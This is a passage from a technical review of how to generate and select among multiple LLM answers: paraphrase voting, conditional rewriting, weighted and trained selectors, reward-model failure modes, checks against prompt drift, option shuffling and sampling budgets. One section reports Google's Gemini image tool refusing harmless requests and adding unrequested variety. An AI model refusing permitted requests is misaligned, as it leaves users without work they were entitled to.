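Wang and colleagues found that varied prompts gave no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling on MATH when the answer was chosen by vote. Zhou and colleagues reported gains from voting over paraphrases, as did Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025) in *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. The studies made different comparisons, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

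Lai and colleagues tested 12 open models. Each model answered the original question and four versions that involved rewriting it, and the most common of the five answers was chosen. This raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems by 2.2 to 9.0 points over a single greedy answer, but voting over five ordinary samples might have raised it as much. They compared their method with ordinary voting at the same number of candidates only for translations into other languages, not for rewordings. On grade-school problems, translations did slightly worse than ordinary voting when the model was Llama 3.1, but better when it was Qwen2.5 and there were at least 16 candidates.

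Zhou and colleagues did use equal numbers of candidates. But on MATH, where Wang and colleagues found no consistent gain, GPT-3.5 gained only 0.5 points from eight unguided paraphrases and 1 point from eight guided ones. The gains were larger when the prompt also included worked solutions. Kozodoi and colleagues' newer test also found only a small advantage over ordinary voting. It seems that paraphrases can help a vote a little, but not reliably across benchmarks.

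Extra randomness doesn't seem to explain the gains that Zhou and colleagues found. They raised the temperature for ordinary voting from 0.7 to 1 on a quarter of the questions from two of their benchmarks. Accuracy stayed at 49 per cent on one benchmark and fell from 68 to 64 per cent on the other.

The kind of variant may also matter. Wang and colleagues apparently used GPT-4o-mini with roles and strategy instructions, as they did in a neighbouring test. A paraphrase lets the model choose its usual method, whereas a strategy instruction may make it use a method it carries out badly. The vote may still be right if the resulting errors are scattered, but it can be wrong if they make an already common error more common. Which will happen can't be predicted from the accuracy of the separate variants.

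Weak variants can lower the accuracy of a vote, as they did for one of the models Lai and colleagues tested. Qwen2.5-72B solved 63.2 per cent of the MATH problems in their original form and 74.0 per cent when it rewrote and solved each problem in one response. Two of the other prompts, which used a separately rewritten question, scored only 23.8 and 22.0 per cent. The vote over all five scored 67.0 per cent, which was lower than the best prompt alone. With the other 11 models, the vote beat every individual prompt on these problems.

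The same model did better with variants of more equal quality. Lai and colleagues put four worked examples in eight orders and took a vote over the eight answers. Qwen2.5-72B scored 75.2 per cent, and on MATH the vote beat the best single order for every model tested. This is some evidence for changing the examples, although the comparison was again with single answers.

### Rewriting only when the candidates disagree

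A program doesn't have to count the reworded candidates together with the others. Lin, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Vote, When to Rewrite*, use a new wording only when the original one fails to produce agreement:

1. The model answers the original question twice. If the answers match, the program returns that answer.
2. If they differ, the model answers twice more. If the new pair matches, the program returns the new answer.
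3. If that pair also differs, the model rewrites the question in simpler terms and solves it once. The program returns this last answer, whatever the first four were.

The chance that two answers match is $\sum_a p(a)^2$, so it is high when one answer dominates and low when the answers are scattered. Lin and colleagues tested whether this is a good guide to when rewriting helps. They sorted 500 MATH problems by how Qwen3-8B's answers agreed, then generated new answers for each group:

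| Which pair agreed | Share of problems | Vote over six answers | One answer after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 66.4% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| Second | 10.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% |
| Neither | 23.6% | 39.7% | 68.3% |

Rewriting slightly reduced accuracy where the answers agreed and greatly increased it where they didn't. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, the full method averaged 75.8 per cent, compared with 68.9 for a vote over six answers. It also solved more problems than a perfect verifier could have by choosing among six answers to the original wording.

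Part of this advantage may come from a limit of about 8,000 tokens per response. When Lin and colleagues doubled the limit, the accuracy of a single answer rose from 61.3 to 76.2 per cent, and the method's lead over voting shrank from 6.9 points to 4.2. Some of the disagreement probably came from solutions that hit the limit, and a simpler question may just have led to shorter solutions.

Agreement among samples can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting often hurt small models on hard science questions. Neither agreement among a few samples nor uncertainty about individual tokens could identify the questions where voting would do harm.

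### Thin votes in small models

A varied pool can also split the votes so widely that the winning answer gets very few. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, using two models with about half a billion and one billion parameters. They compared a vote among five samples with one greedy answer on 200 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. They ran each model normally and with its weights compressed to 4 bits, which made eight tests in all.

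Across eight tests, the vote corrected a wrong greedy answer on 4 to 12.5 per cent of questions and replaced a right one with a wrong one on 3 to 10.5 per cent. Voting raised accuracy in seven of the tests and lowered it by 3 points in the other, which used the compressed Qwen model on MATH.

In 80 to 90 per cent of the harmful cases, the winning answer had no more than two of the five votes. The right answer was among the five in 42 to 67 per cent of these cases but lost. Compression made the answers more varied (Qwen averaged 4.2 different answers out of five, up from 3.8), and the winner's share of the votes fell. Yang and colleagues had only one set of random samples for each test, so they don't claim that compression caused the extra harm. The samples also came from a single instruction. Still, if a prompt ensemble yields five different answers to a question, a vote can't identify the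 right one, even if it is among them.

### Overriding the vote

Selection can't help when the pool contains no correct answer. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) generated 16 answers to each of 150 competition questions with three open reasoning models. The majority vote was right 78.4 per cent of the time, and the pool contained a right answer 87.7 per cent of the time. When the vote was wrong, the pool contained the right answer in only 43 per cent of cases. The other 57 per cent need new candidates, which a different prompt might supply.

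Ma and Zhang tried several sources of new candidates, taking eight more answers from each and replacing the original answer only if enough of the eight agreed on a different one. More reasoning from the same model rarely changed anything. When the model wrote programs instead, requiring six of the eight to agree corrected 2.59 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Requiring only five corrected 2.81 but introduced 0.67.

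This rule is more cautious than an equal mixture because it treats the original instruction as the default. In the second voting case above, at least six of B's eight answers would agree on the shared error about 32 per cent of the time, so A's correct result would be kept roughly two times in three. A large equal mixture would nearly always lose it. In the first case, however, most of the benefit would be lost, because at least six of B's eight answers would agree on the right one only 5 per cent of the time.

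Ma and Zhang also used a second model to supply the eight answers. The combination was sometimes more accurate than the weaker model, but had no clear advantage over the stronger model alone. When the weakest model provided the default, the result was less accurate than a vote over the stronger model's eight answers. The same probably applies to mixing instructions when one is clearly and consistently better.

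### Weighted votes and trained selectors

Some newer methods look at more than the number of votes. Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, give longer solutions less weight, because they are more often wrong. If a solution's length is $l$ standard deviations above the mean, its initial weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{l}}$$

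A solution one standard deviation shorter than average counts for 0.73 of a vote, and a solution one standard deviation longer counts for 0.27. The program then adjusts the weights after each question, treating the majority answer as correct. This method consistently outperformed ordinary voting in tests on 11 models and eight datasets.

In a prompt ensemble, though, length may depend on the instruction. Telling the model to solve a smaller version first will usually make the solution longer, whether or not it is right, so favoring shorter solutions would unfairly reduce that strategy's influence. Comparing each solution's length only with that of others from the same instruction might avoid this.

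*Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) trains a small program on questions with known answers to rank candidate answers. The program ranks answers using their votes relative to the most popular answer, their length and their similarity to the other answers. It also uses measures of whether the reasoning stays on topic and whether solutions with the same answer pass through similar steps. With 99 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B, ranking beat voting by a relative 3.6 per cent on MATH and by 6.8 and 8.0 per cent on two sets of factual questions. On one of the factual sets, ranking 18 responses did better than voting over 99.

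The measure of shared steps could be misleading in a mixed pool. Agreement between two different methods is arguably stronger evidence for an answer than agreement between two near-identical solutions, as Saparkhan and colleagues found with written reasoning and programs. A ranker trained on samples from one instruction might learn the opposite, so it would need training on a mixed pool.

A language model can also read all the candidates together and name the best one. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to do this. They gave it sets of 2 to 16 solutions, of which at least one but no more than half were correct, and rewarded it for picking a correct one. The table shows the results with eight candidates from the same base model, as percentages of problems solved. They used one selector trained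 on mathematics and another trained on code:

| How the answer was chosen | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no selection | 37.9 | 25.0 | 33.5 |
| Vote | 52.6 | 25.0 | – |
| Untrained selector | 38.3 | 26.7 | 34.7 |
| Trained selector | 54.2 | 36.3 | 36.8 |
| Perfect selector | 60.0 | 53.3 | 45.6 |

On HMMT, a difficult school competition, the vote was no better than a single candidate, but the trained selector was 11 points better. Without training, the selector was barely better than a single candidate. On code, even the trained selector achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain, so running tests is still better where they exist.

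Toshniwal and colleagues also found that the selector worked on solutions from larger models, although they trained it only on solutions from the smallest. It may therefore also work on solutions that are unlike its training data because they came from a different prompt. But the candidates all came from one instruction, so this remains to be tested.

### Judges, noisy scores and reward models

Essays and advice have no short final answer to count in a vote. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) adapted voting to such text. With more samples, accuracy on mathematics rose from 64 to 74 per cent, but the quality of the open-ended text rose by only a fraction of a point. Raising the temperature made the text worse. It is still unclear whether richer ways of adding variety would do better. Most people choosing among such texts will use a judge or a reward model.

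Wang and colleagues tested whether varied prompts still help when a model judges the answers. GPT-4o-mini rated the solutions to each MATH problem, and the program kept the ten highest-scoring ones. For code, the model wrote ten unit tests. Roles and strategy instructions still helped in both cases.

However, the scoring was lenient. A MATH problem counted as solved if any of the top ten solutions was correct, and a program counted as correct if it passed at least one of the ten tests. A user who needs a single answer would still have to choose among the ten, and that may be the hardest part. (The judge should also assess candidates against the user's own request, not the altered instruction.)

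Wang and colleagues also derive a bound for noisy scores. Suppose a candidate's score is its true quality plus independent random noise of strength $\sigma$, and the best correct candidate's true quality is at least $\gamma$ above that of every wrong one. If the program keeps the top $k$ of $N$ candidates, the chance that it misses the best correct one is at most

$$\frac{N-1}{k}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\gamma^2}{4\sigma^2}\Big)$$

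With 100 candidates and $\gamma = 5\sigma$, the bound is 2 per cent when the program keeps ten and 19 per cent when it keeps one. At $\gamma = 4\sigma$, it is 18 per cent for ten and above 100 per cent for one, so in the latter case it guarantees nothing. The bound is loose because it adds up the risk from every wrong candidate, but it still shows why keeping ten is much easier than choosing one, and why the task gets harder as the pool grows.

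The assumption of independent noise is a more serious problem. A reward model may consistently overrate a certain kind of wrong answer, such as a confident proof with a missing step, and more candidates mean more chances for one to appear. Suppose each candidate is correct with probability 0.30 and has a 0.01 chance of containing an error that the reward model prefers to any correct answer. Best-of-n succeeds only if the pool has a correct candidate and no such error, which has the probability

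$$0.99^n - 0.69^n$$

This is 30 per cent for one candidate, 88 per cent for ten and 37 per cent for a hundred. With a perfect verifier, it would keep rising towards 100 per cent.

The experiments provide some support for this concern. Lin and colleagues used a reward model with 8 billion parameters to choose among Qwen3-8B's solutions to 500 MATH problems. Its choices were correct 86.2 per cent of the time with four candidates and 85.8 with eight, while voting went from 87.4 to 87.8. The reward model's drop of two problems is too small to show a clear decline, but doubling the number of candidates did not improve its results. With six candidates, it did worse than voting on mathematics for all three models tested, by an average of 1.9 to 5.5 points, and slightly better on programming. Marina and colleagues describe a flawed quality score whose choices got worse as the pool grew.

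Each of these pools came from a single instruction, so they don't show whether varying the instruction makes the problem worse. It could if one variant produces most of the errors that the reward model overrates. In the example above, the average rate of 1 per cent might come entirely from one of five instructions, with a rate of 5 per cent. That instruction's accuracy could look normal because 19 out of 20 of its candidates would be free of the error, but in a large pool it would supply most of the wrong answers that the reward model picks.

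## Keeping candidates faithful to the original request

The further an instruction variant departs from the user's request, the more likely the resulting candidate is to answer a different question. A reward model that scores only the candidate's quality may not penalize this.

### Kinds of drift

The earlier problem of seating eight people at a round table, with Ann and Bob not next to each other, can illustrate five kinds of drift. The usual answer is 3,600, with rotations counted as the same seating.

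| Kind of drift | Change to the instruction | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lost condition | The question no longer mentions Ann and Bob | 5,040 |
| Added condition | Ann and Bob must sit directly opposite each other | 720 |
| Ambiguity silently settled | The table has eight numbered seats | 28,800 |
| Different tone or audience | "You are a teacher of seven-year-olds" | 3,600, with a story about a birthday party |
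| Wrong method | "Treat Ann and Bob as one person" | 1,440 |

The idea in the last row counts the seatings in which Ann and Bob do sit together. Subtracting these from 5,040 gives the right answer, but a model that takes the hint as the whole method will stop at 1,440. Checking the wording of the user's question wouldn't catch this mistake, because the prompt still contains it word for word. The teacher role doesn't change the final answer, so an automatic check would pass it, but a student who needs a proof can't use a story about a birthday party.

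Rewriting can also drop items from a list, swap who did what to whom, or replace a specific name with a general category. *When Less is More* (2026) lists these errors in its study of models that compress a text and then reconstruct it.

Altering an instruction can change how often a model responds that it doesn't know. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, the six models that gave more correct answers after paraphrasing the question also gave more wrong ones. GPT-3.5's share of correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent, and its share of wrong answers from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent, because it declined to answer far fewer questions.

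### How one faulty variant can win a vote

A higher temperature also produces wrong answers, but the errors are mostly independent because each candidate's tokens are sampled separately. Candidates generated from a faulty prompt variant all start from the same fault in the prompt.

Suppose a program generates ten answers to the seating problem from each of four paraphrases. Three paraphrases are faithful, and each yields three correct answers and seven scattered errors. The fourth leaves out the condition about Ann and Bob, and all ten of its answers are 5,040. That wrong answer wins the vote by ten to nine. A perfect verifier would still find the nine correct answers, so the faulty paraphrase would only waste a quarter of the candidates.

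The danger comes from the way the errors cluster, even if their average number is the same. Compare two programs that each generate 40 candidates. In the first, every candidate independently has a 5 per cent chance of overlooking the condition. In the second, each of four paraphrases has a 5 per cent chance of losing it, and a paraphrase that does so spoils all ten of its candidates. Both programs produce two such errors per question on average. But the chance of ten or more is about 0.002 per cent for the first program, and for the second it is

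$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 18.5\%$$

Errors from ordinary sampling can also cluster if the user's own wording is misleading, as in Zhou and colleagues' electricity bill problem. A faulty variant can introduce misleading wording that the original request didn't have.

### Missing information in paraphrases

Chen and colleagues give an example of how much a paraphrase can leave out. Lorraine has 30 small stickers and 40 large ones. She trades 90 per cent of the small stickers for large buttons, at three stickers per button. She trades half of the large stickers for large buttons, one for one, and the other half for small buttons, at three buttons per sticker. She ends up with 9 + 20 + 60 = 89 buttons.

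The researchers told GPT-3.5 to make the problem clearer without adding or removing anything. Both of its paraphrases left out the final question and the price of a large button in small stickers. One also omitted the trade in large stickers, and the other omitted the trade in small ones. Neither paraphrase contained enough information to solve the problem.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to show each paraphrase next to the original question. Both of these combined prompts produced the correct answer, 89, while the original alone produced 107, so 89 won the vote two to one. Ordinary self-consistency with five samples gave 110, 107, 107, 80 and 0, so it returned 107.

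This is a single example that the researchers chose. It is a little odd that such defective paraphrases helped at all, but they may have changed the input enough to lead the model to a different solution. The remedy also keeps any misleading wording from the original in every prompt, whereas a faithful paraphrase that replaces the original can remove it.

A stronger model might leave out less when paraphrasing. In a test on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4's paraphrases improved the results of weaker models, with one exception. They didn't establish whether this was because GPT-4 preserved more of the information or because it wrote more helpfully. Chen and colleagues suggest adding a separate verifier to reject bad paraphrases.

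### Checking variants and candidates

A program can guard against drift at several points:

1. Before writing any variants, it lists the request's constraints, such as names, numbers, exclusions, format, audience and the exact thing the user wants. It then checks each variant against the list.
2. It tests whether the original and the variant entail each other.
3. It keeps the original request as one of the variants.
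4. It judges every candidate against the original text.
5. If it chooses by vote, it limits how many votes one variant can give to any answer.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses a version of this check that needs very little compute. Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrases a mathematics problem, and a program accepts the paraphrase only if it contains exactly the same numbers as the original, each appearing the same number of times. Otherwise, Gemini paraphrases the problem again.

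Both sticker paraphrases would have failed this test, because one lacks the 50 per cent and the other the 90 per cent. But the test wouldn't have detected the missing question. It would also accept a version in which Lorraine has 40 small stickers and 30 large ones, or a seating problem that omits Ann and Bob's refusal to sit together, because the refusal contains no number. Questions about the text can catch some of these errors. In *When Less is More*, a model writes questions whose answers are exact phrases from the original, to test whether the reconstructed text still supports the same answers. For the seating problem, one question might be "Who refuses to sit together?"

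One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Eight people sit at a round table, and Ann and Bob are not neighbours" entails "Eight people sit at a round table", but not the other way round. So if a variant has only lost a condition, the original entails the variant, but the variant doesn't entail the original. If it has only gained a condition, the reverse is true. A test in one direction would therefore miss one of these errors.

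*Same Question, Different Answers* used two language models to check whether pairs of questions were equivalent. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the two questions had the same meaning and assumptions and could have the same answer. A smaller model then tested whether each question entailed the other. Five people checked about 1,250 pairs, and their verdicts agreed with the automatic ones on 92.4 per cent of pairs from GSM8K and 98.0 per cent from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions.

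Even 92.4 per cent may not be enough for a large pool. If the other 7.6 per cent were all faulty paraphrases that had passed, and such errors were independent, a set of eight would contain at least one on nearly half of the questions:

$$1 - 0.924^8 \approx 47\%$$

Requiring a second judge to agree raised the GSM8K figure to about 97.7 per cent, which would reduce the chance to 17 per cent. It also cut the average number of paraphrases per question from 8.4 to 7.3 with GPT-5 as the second judge, and to 4.4 with GPT-5.4-mini.

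The stricter check also suggests that faulty paraphrases can make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. With one judge, GPT-4.1-mini's result on the original GSM8K question differed from its majority result on the paraphrases for 2.66 per cent of questions. Adding GPT-5 as a second judge reduced this to 1.35 per cent. For GPT-3.5, the figure stayed at about 12.7 per cent, so most of its sensitivity seems to be real.

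How well automatic checks work depends on the kind of rewording. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared its filters with human verdicts on 4,452 paraphrases. Of the paraphrases that the filters accepted, 93 per cent of the formal-style ones met the human standard, but only 43 per cent of those that changed between active and passive voice did. Besides keeping the meaning, a paraphrase had to sound natural and make only the requested kind of change, so many of the failures may have kept the meaning. The researchers had tuned the filters to match those same verdicts, so the filters might do worse on new text. When no paraphrase passed, the program used the original sentence, which is a sensible fallback for sampling too.

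A filter can also reject good paraphrases, which reduces the variety of the pool. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), GPT-5-mini checked GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on paraphrases. It rejected only about 2 per cent of those GPT-4o-mini had accepted, but it judged that GPT-4o-mini had wrongly rejected 8 to 9 per cent of good paraphrases in one set of texts and 36 to 52 per cent in another. Of the 45 paraphrases in one group that GPT-4o-mini accepted and GPT-5-mini rejected, only seven had changed the intent.

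Subtle changes to technical statements are harder to detect. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) tested whether a frontier model could tell when a formal version of a mathematical statement had drifted from the original. The model missed roughly a third of the drifted versions at a setting where it wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the faithful ones. Another method, which generated test statements and used the proof assistant Lean to check entailment, made about 72 per cent fewer errors than the frontier model.

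Entailment tests are of little use when the prompt is varied by adding a role, strategy or idea, because the user's question stays the same. For these additions, Wang and colleagues advise testing whether a type of change lowers output quality before using it.

Keeping the original prompt as one of the variants limits the damage if all the checks fail. Suppose 10 of 40 candidates come from the original prompt, and each of those 10 has a 30 per cent chance of being correct. Even if every other variant is useless, the chance that the pool contains no correct candidate is $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8 per cent. This helps best-of-n with a reliable verifier much more than it helps a vote, where the 10 candidates from the original could easily lose to the other 30.

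**Judging the candidates.** A variant that passes the earlier checks can still lead to a bad answer. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) found that paraphrasing a question with almost no change in meaning could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In one example, the model's later layers increasingly favoured the correct answer for the original question but moved towards the wrong answer for an equivalent paraphrase. Comparing only the questions would not detect this error.

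The judge should see the original request and the candidate, but not the variant, which might make the candidate look more relevant than it is. In the seating example, the judge would only have to notice that the solutions with the answer 5,040 never mention Ann and Bob. Judges can more easily check whether a candidate meets the request than whether its facts are right, so this step won't catch every wrong answer.

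The choice of judge matters too. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models as judges on three benchmarks. On one benchmark, their agreement scores ranged from 0.271 to 0.875, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top three on all three benchmarks. When comparing two answers, Qwen3 8B favoured one position about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no such bias. These benchmarks measure general judging ability, not drift detection, so the results are only a rough guide. Judging each candidate separately against the list of constraints at least avoids position bias.

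In the example with four paraphrases, suppose the program counts at most three votes from each variant for any one answer. The correct answer keeps its nine votes, and 5,040 drops from ten to three.

But a limit also weakens an unusually good variant. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, one GSM8K problem had a solve rate of 5 per cent in its original wording and 100 per cent in a paraphrase. Suppose ten candidates come from that paraphrase and thirty from three wordings as bad as the original, and 20 per cent of those thirty make the same mistake. On average, the right answer would get 11.5 votes and the mistake six. With a limit of three, the right answer would get about 4.5 and would usually lose.

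A program can't tell these two situations apart from the votes alone. When all the candidates from one variant agree on an answer that is rare among the other variants, the program could recheck that variant's wording before deciding whether to count those candidates in full.

### Changes that preserve the meaning exactly

Some changes don't need a judge, because a program can make them by a fixed rule and then reverse their effect on the answer. The best-known example is shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question. If "heat" moves from A to C and the model answers C, the program records a vote for "heat".

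*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) used shuffling in Medprompt, a method for answering medical exam questions with GPT-4. The prompt included five solved examples similar to the question. The program shuffled the answer options five times, had the model reason through the question each time, and returned the most common answer. According to Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting*, this step raised accuracy on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, from 88.4 to 90.2 per cent.

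It is unclear how much of this 1.8-point gain came from shuffling, because the same step replaced a single answer with a vote over five answers. A vote without shuffling might have produced as large a gain.

Shuffling is most useful when a model favours a position regardless of what it contains. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an extreme example from Phi-3-mini, a small model. The question was what type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options were heat, light, solar and electrical. The program rotated the options so that each one took a turn in position A, and the model chose A every time:

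| Option in position A | Probability of A | Probability of "heat" |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Solar | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Light | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The model was right when "heat" was in position A. A vote over the four orders ties four ways, because each option wins once. Averaging the probabilities works better, because the three orders in the table contribute 0.30 to the average for "heat" and 0.14 to 0.17 for each of the others, and the model also favoured "heat" in the fourth order. If an API doesn't return probabilities, a program could estimate them by generating several answers for each order.

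Four options can appear in 24 orders, but four rotations are enough to put each option in each position once. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites Hanna and Feng as finding that rotating the options often improves accuracy.

Order can matter even when the likely answers stay where they are. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested questions with 20 options, of which only three were plausible to the model. The table shows the share of answers that changed after each kind of shuffle:

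| Options shuffled | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 17.8% | 11.0% |
| The three plausible ones | 14.0% | 7.2% |
| The other 17 | 15.3% | 6.0% |

Shuffling the options therefore gives these fairly small models some variety without the risk of changing the question. It also helped in a small test in *PageRecall* (2026), where the system had chosen the last of four options for 22 of 50 questions. The program took three votes, each with the options in a different order, and kept the original answer if all three differed. This changed four answers and raised accuracy from 84 to 92 per cent.

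Strong models gain less from shuffling. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) found that it made no meaningful difference to eight reasoning models on the US law school admission test. The six larger models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, each got at least 93 per cent of 1,037 questions right in the original order, so there were few errors to correct. *Bits or permutations?* also reports a result by Tamba, who tried every order on four hosted models and could detect position bias only when accuracy was between about 60 and 95 per cent.

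When shuffling options, a program has to handle ones such as "all of the above" or "both A and C" separately, because they depend on their position or on the other letters. It can leave them in place, update the letters or skip the question. Renaming every variable consistently and reordering facts that don't depend on each other can also preserve the meaning exactly, but the answers may be less accurate. In Han and colleagues' tests, algebra accuracy dropped after variables were renamed.

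### Google's images of people

Google's Gemini app added variety where the request ruled it out. In February 2024, Google paused the app's ability to generate images of people, about three weeks after launching it. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported criticism of how the images showed the race of historical figures. The images included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, according to Gizmodo (2024), and the app appeared to refuse requests for images of white people.

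Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the errors the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

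Raghavan's post on this case mentions only "tuning," not rewritten prompts, so it doesn't establish that Gemini altered users' instructions, though people often cite the case as an example of hidden prompt changes. But a hidden instruction to vary the ethnicity of the people in every image could cause the same error, because it would add a condition that conflicts with the request. Users who couldn't see the instruction would not know why the image was wrong.

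The case also shows that checking only explicit constraints can miss implied ones. A request for German soldiers in 1943 doesn't mention ethnicity, but the historical setting limits who should appear. Before varying a feature, a program therefore has to check whether the request states or implies anything about it.

### When a request has several reasonable readings

Varying the meaning of a request can help if the user left it open, but the same change can be drift if the user was specific. Raghavan argues that someone who asks for images of football players or a person walking a dog may well want to see a range of people, whereas someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" should get exactly that.

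Text requests can be ambiguous in the same way. The seating problem leaves open whether rotating everyone by one seat creates a new arrangement. The answer is 3,600 if it doesn't and 28,800 if it does. Silently adding numbered seats to a variant causes drift, but a program helps the user if it gives both answers and explains the difference.

When a request has several reasonable readings, the program can ask the model to list them and write one prompt variant for each. It then generates several candidates per variant, chooses the best one for each reading and shows them together, each with the reading it assumes. It shouldn't take a vote across readings, because candidates for different readings answer different questions.

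Suppose 70 per cent of the people who send the same request mean one thing and 30 per cent mean another. A program that always returns an answer to the more common reading will fail the other 30 per cent, however many candidates it generates. Showing one good answer to each reading would serve everyone, although each user would have to look at two answers.

Extra answers are a small burden on the user when they are pictures or short texts, but a larger one when they are long reports, so for reports it may be better to ask the user a question first. If the program can't ask and can return only one answer, it should choose the most likely interpretation of the request and state its assumption so that the user can correct it. The program also has to leave out far-fetched interpretations, or the extra answers will annoy the user more than they help.

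## Dividing the budget and testing the gain

A user with a fixed budget has to decide how many candidates each question gets and how many instruction variants to spread them over. If a verifier can check the candidates automatically, it makes sense to start with one instruction and vary it only where it fails:

1. Fix the budget in money or total tokens, and pick the best single instruction using a few questions with known answers.
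2. Run a pilot with up to ten candidates per question from that instruction. Stop work on a question once the verifier accepts a candidate.
3. Divide the unsolved questions at random into two groups. Give one group more candidates from the same instruction, and the other group candidates from a few task-wide variants, such as fixed strategy instructions.
4. If the variants solve more, use them on all the unsolved questions. Then ask the model for several ideas for each question that remains, and generate one candidate per idea.
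5. Stop when a new round of variants solves nothing new.

Without such a verifier, the user can run these steps on questions with known answers and apply the best mixture to the rest.

### What the pilot can and can't tell you

An extra candidate is worth little on a question that the model usually solves, and also on one that it almost never solves. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the value of one more candidate, after $k$ planned ones with success rate $p$, as

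$$p(1-p)^k$$

After ten candidates, the chance that the next one is the first correct answer is 0.008 for a question with $p = 0.3$, 0.016 for one with $p = 0.02$ and 0.001 for one with $p = 0.001$. The eleventh candidate should therefore go to the question with $p = 0.02$. The user doesn't know $p$ in advance, so a pilot is needed to estimate it. *AdaBoN* (2025) takes the same approach with scored answers, spending a fixed initial budget on every prompt before deciding how to divide the rest.

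A model may fail to solve a question in the pilot just by chance. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of 100 questions on each attempt. It will fail ten times in a row on about 35 of them, and ten more candidates from the original prompt would solve about 23 of those. Someone who tried ten reworded prompts on the 35 failures and solved 23 could easily credit the rewording. This is why step 3 gives half of the unsolved questions more candidates from the original prompt.

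In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) took questions that small models had failed in six ordinary attempts and ran the models six more times without random sampling. In five of these runs, they also overwrote some of the model's internal numbers. The six runs solved 10 to 29 per cent of the failed questions, depending on the model and benchmark. The gain was much smaller when the total number of attempts stayed the same. Replacing one ordinary attempt with one altered run solved only about 1.7 more questions per 1,000 on average.

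### Why task-wide variants come first

In a test by Wang and colleagues with 50 candidates per HumanEval problem, fixed strategy instructions led to more solved problems than the plain prompt, with about as many output tokens. Ideas written for each question also led to more solved problems than the plain prompt at the same number of output tokens, including those used to write the ideas. With ten candidates, combining strategy instructions with ideas from GPT-3.5-turbo gave relative gains of 3.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and up to 9.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

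The case for problem-specific ideas is strongest on questions where the plain prompt nearly always fails. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) collected 1,833 programming problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. They had the model map out approaches as a tree and choose four different paths through it, then used each path as the instruction for one candidate. These four candidates solved 155 problems, compared with 42 for four ordinary candidates and about 60 for four sampled at the best temperature.

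Planning added about 25 per cent to the budget for each problem, roughly as much as a fifth candidate would. That can't explain the gap, because a fifth ordinary candidate would have raised the number solved from 60 to 75 at most. Gurung and colleagues estimate that ordinary sampling would need about 26 candidates per problem to solve 155, but they assume that the number solved rises in a straight line with the number of candidates. A curve through their results for 4 and 64 candidates gives about 17. Even with the plans, more than 90 per cent of the problems remained unsolved.

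### How many variants to use

If a good idea matters more than luck in carrying it out, each idea should get few candidates. Suppose one idea in ten is good, a good idea succeeds half of the time and a bad one never does. With 40 candidates, the chance of solving the question is:

| Number of ideas | Candidates per idea | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10% |
| 10 | 4 | 63% |
| 20 | 2 | 79% |
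| 40 | 1 | 87% |

Wang and colleagues compared 1, 50 and 100 ideas, and their results fit this pattern, with a single idea clearly doing worst. The calculation assumes that the ideas are different, though, and a model can run out of different ideas.

*GuidedSampling* (Handa, Parmar et al., 2025) prompts the model for one concept at a time, such as the name of a theorem, and shows it those already listed. The list ends at a set length or when the model finds no more useful concepts. On one maximization problem, 892 of 1,000 ordinary solutions used the same inequality, which led to a wrong answer. With the list, only 77 used it.

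They also derive a condition under which such hints help. If a relevant concept triples the chance of success and an irrelevant one never works, more than a third of the concepts must be relevant. The small models they tested usually met the condition, but Qwen2.5-3B did not on programming. A model that writes poor ideas may therefore do better with fixed strategies.

Requesting several ideas per call is better than requesting one. In Wang and colleagues' test, requests for 10 or 50 ideas led to more solved problems than 50 separate requests for one idea, with the same total number of output tokens. Larger batches didn't always use fewer tokens overall, so the advantage may come partly from less overlap between ideas.

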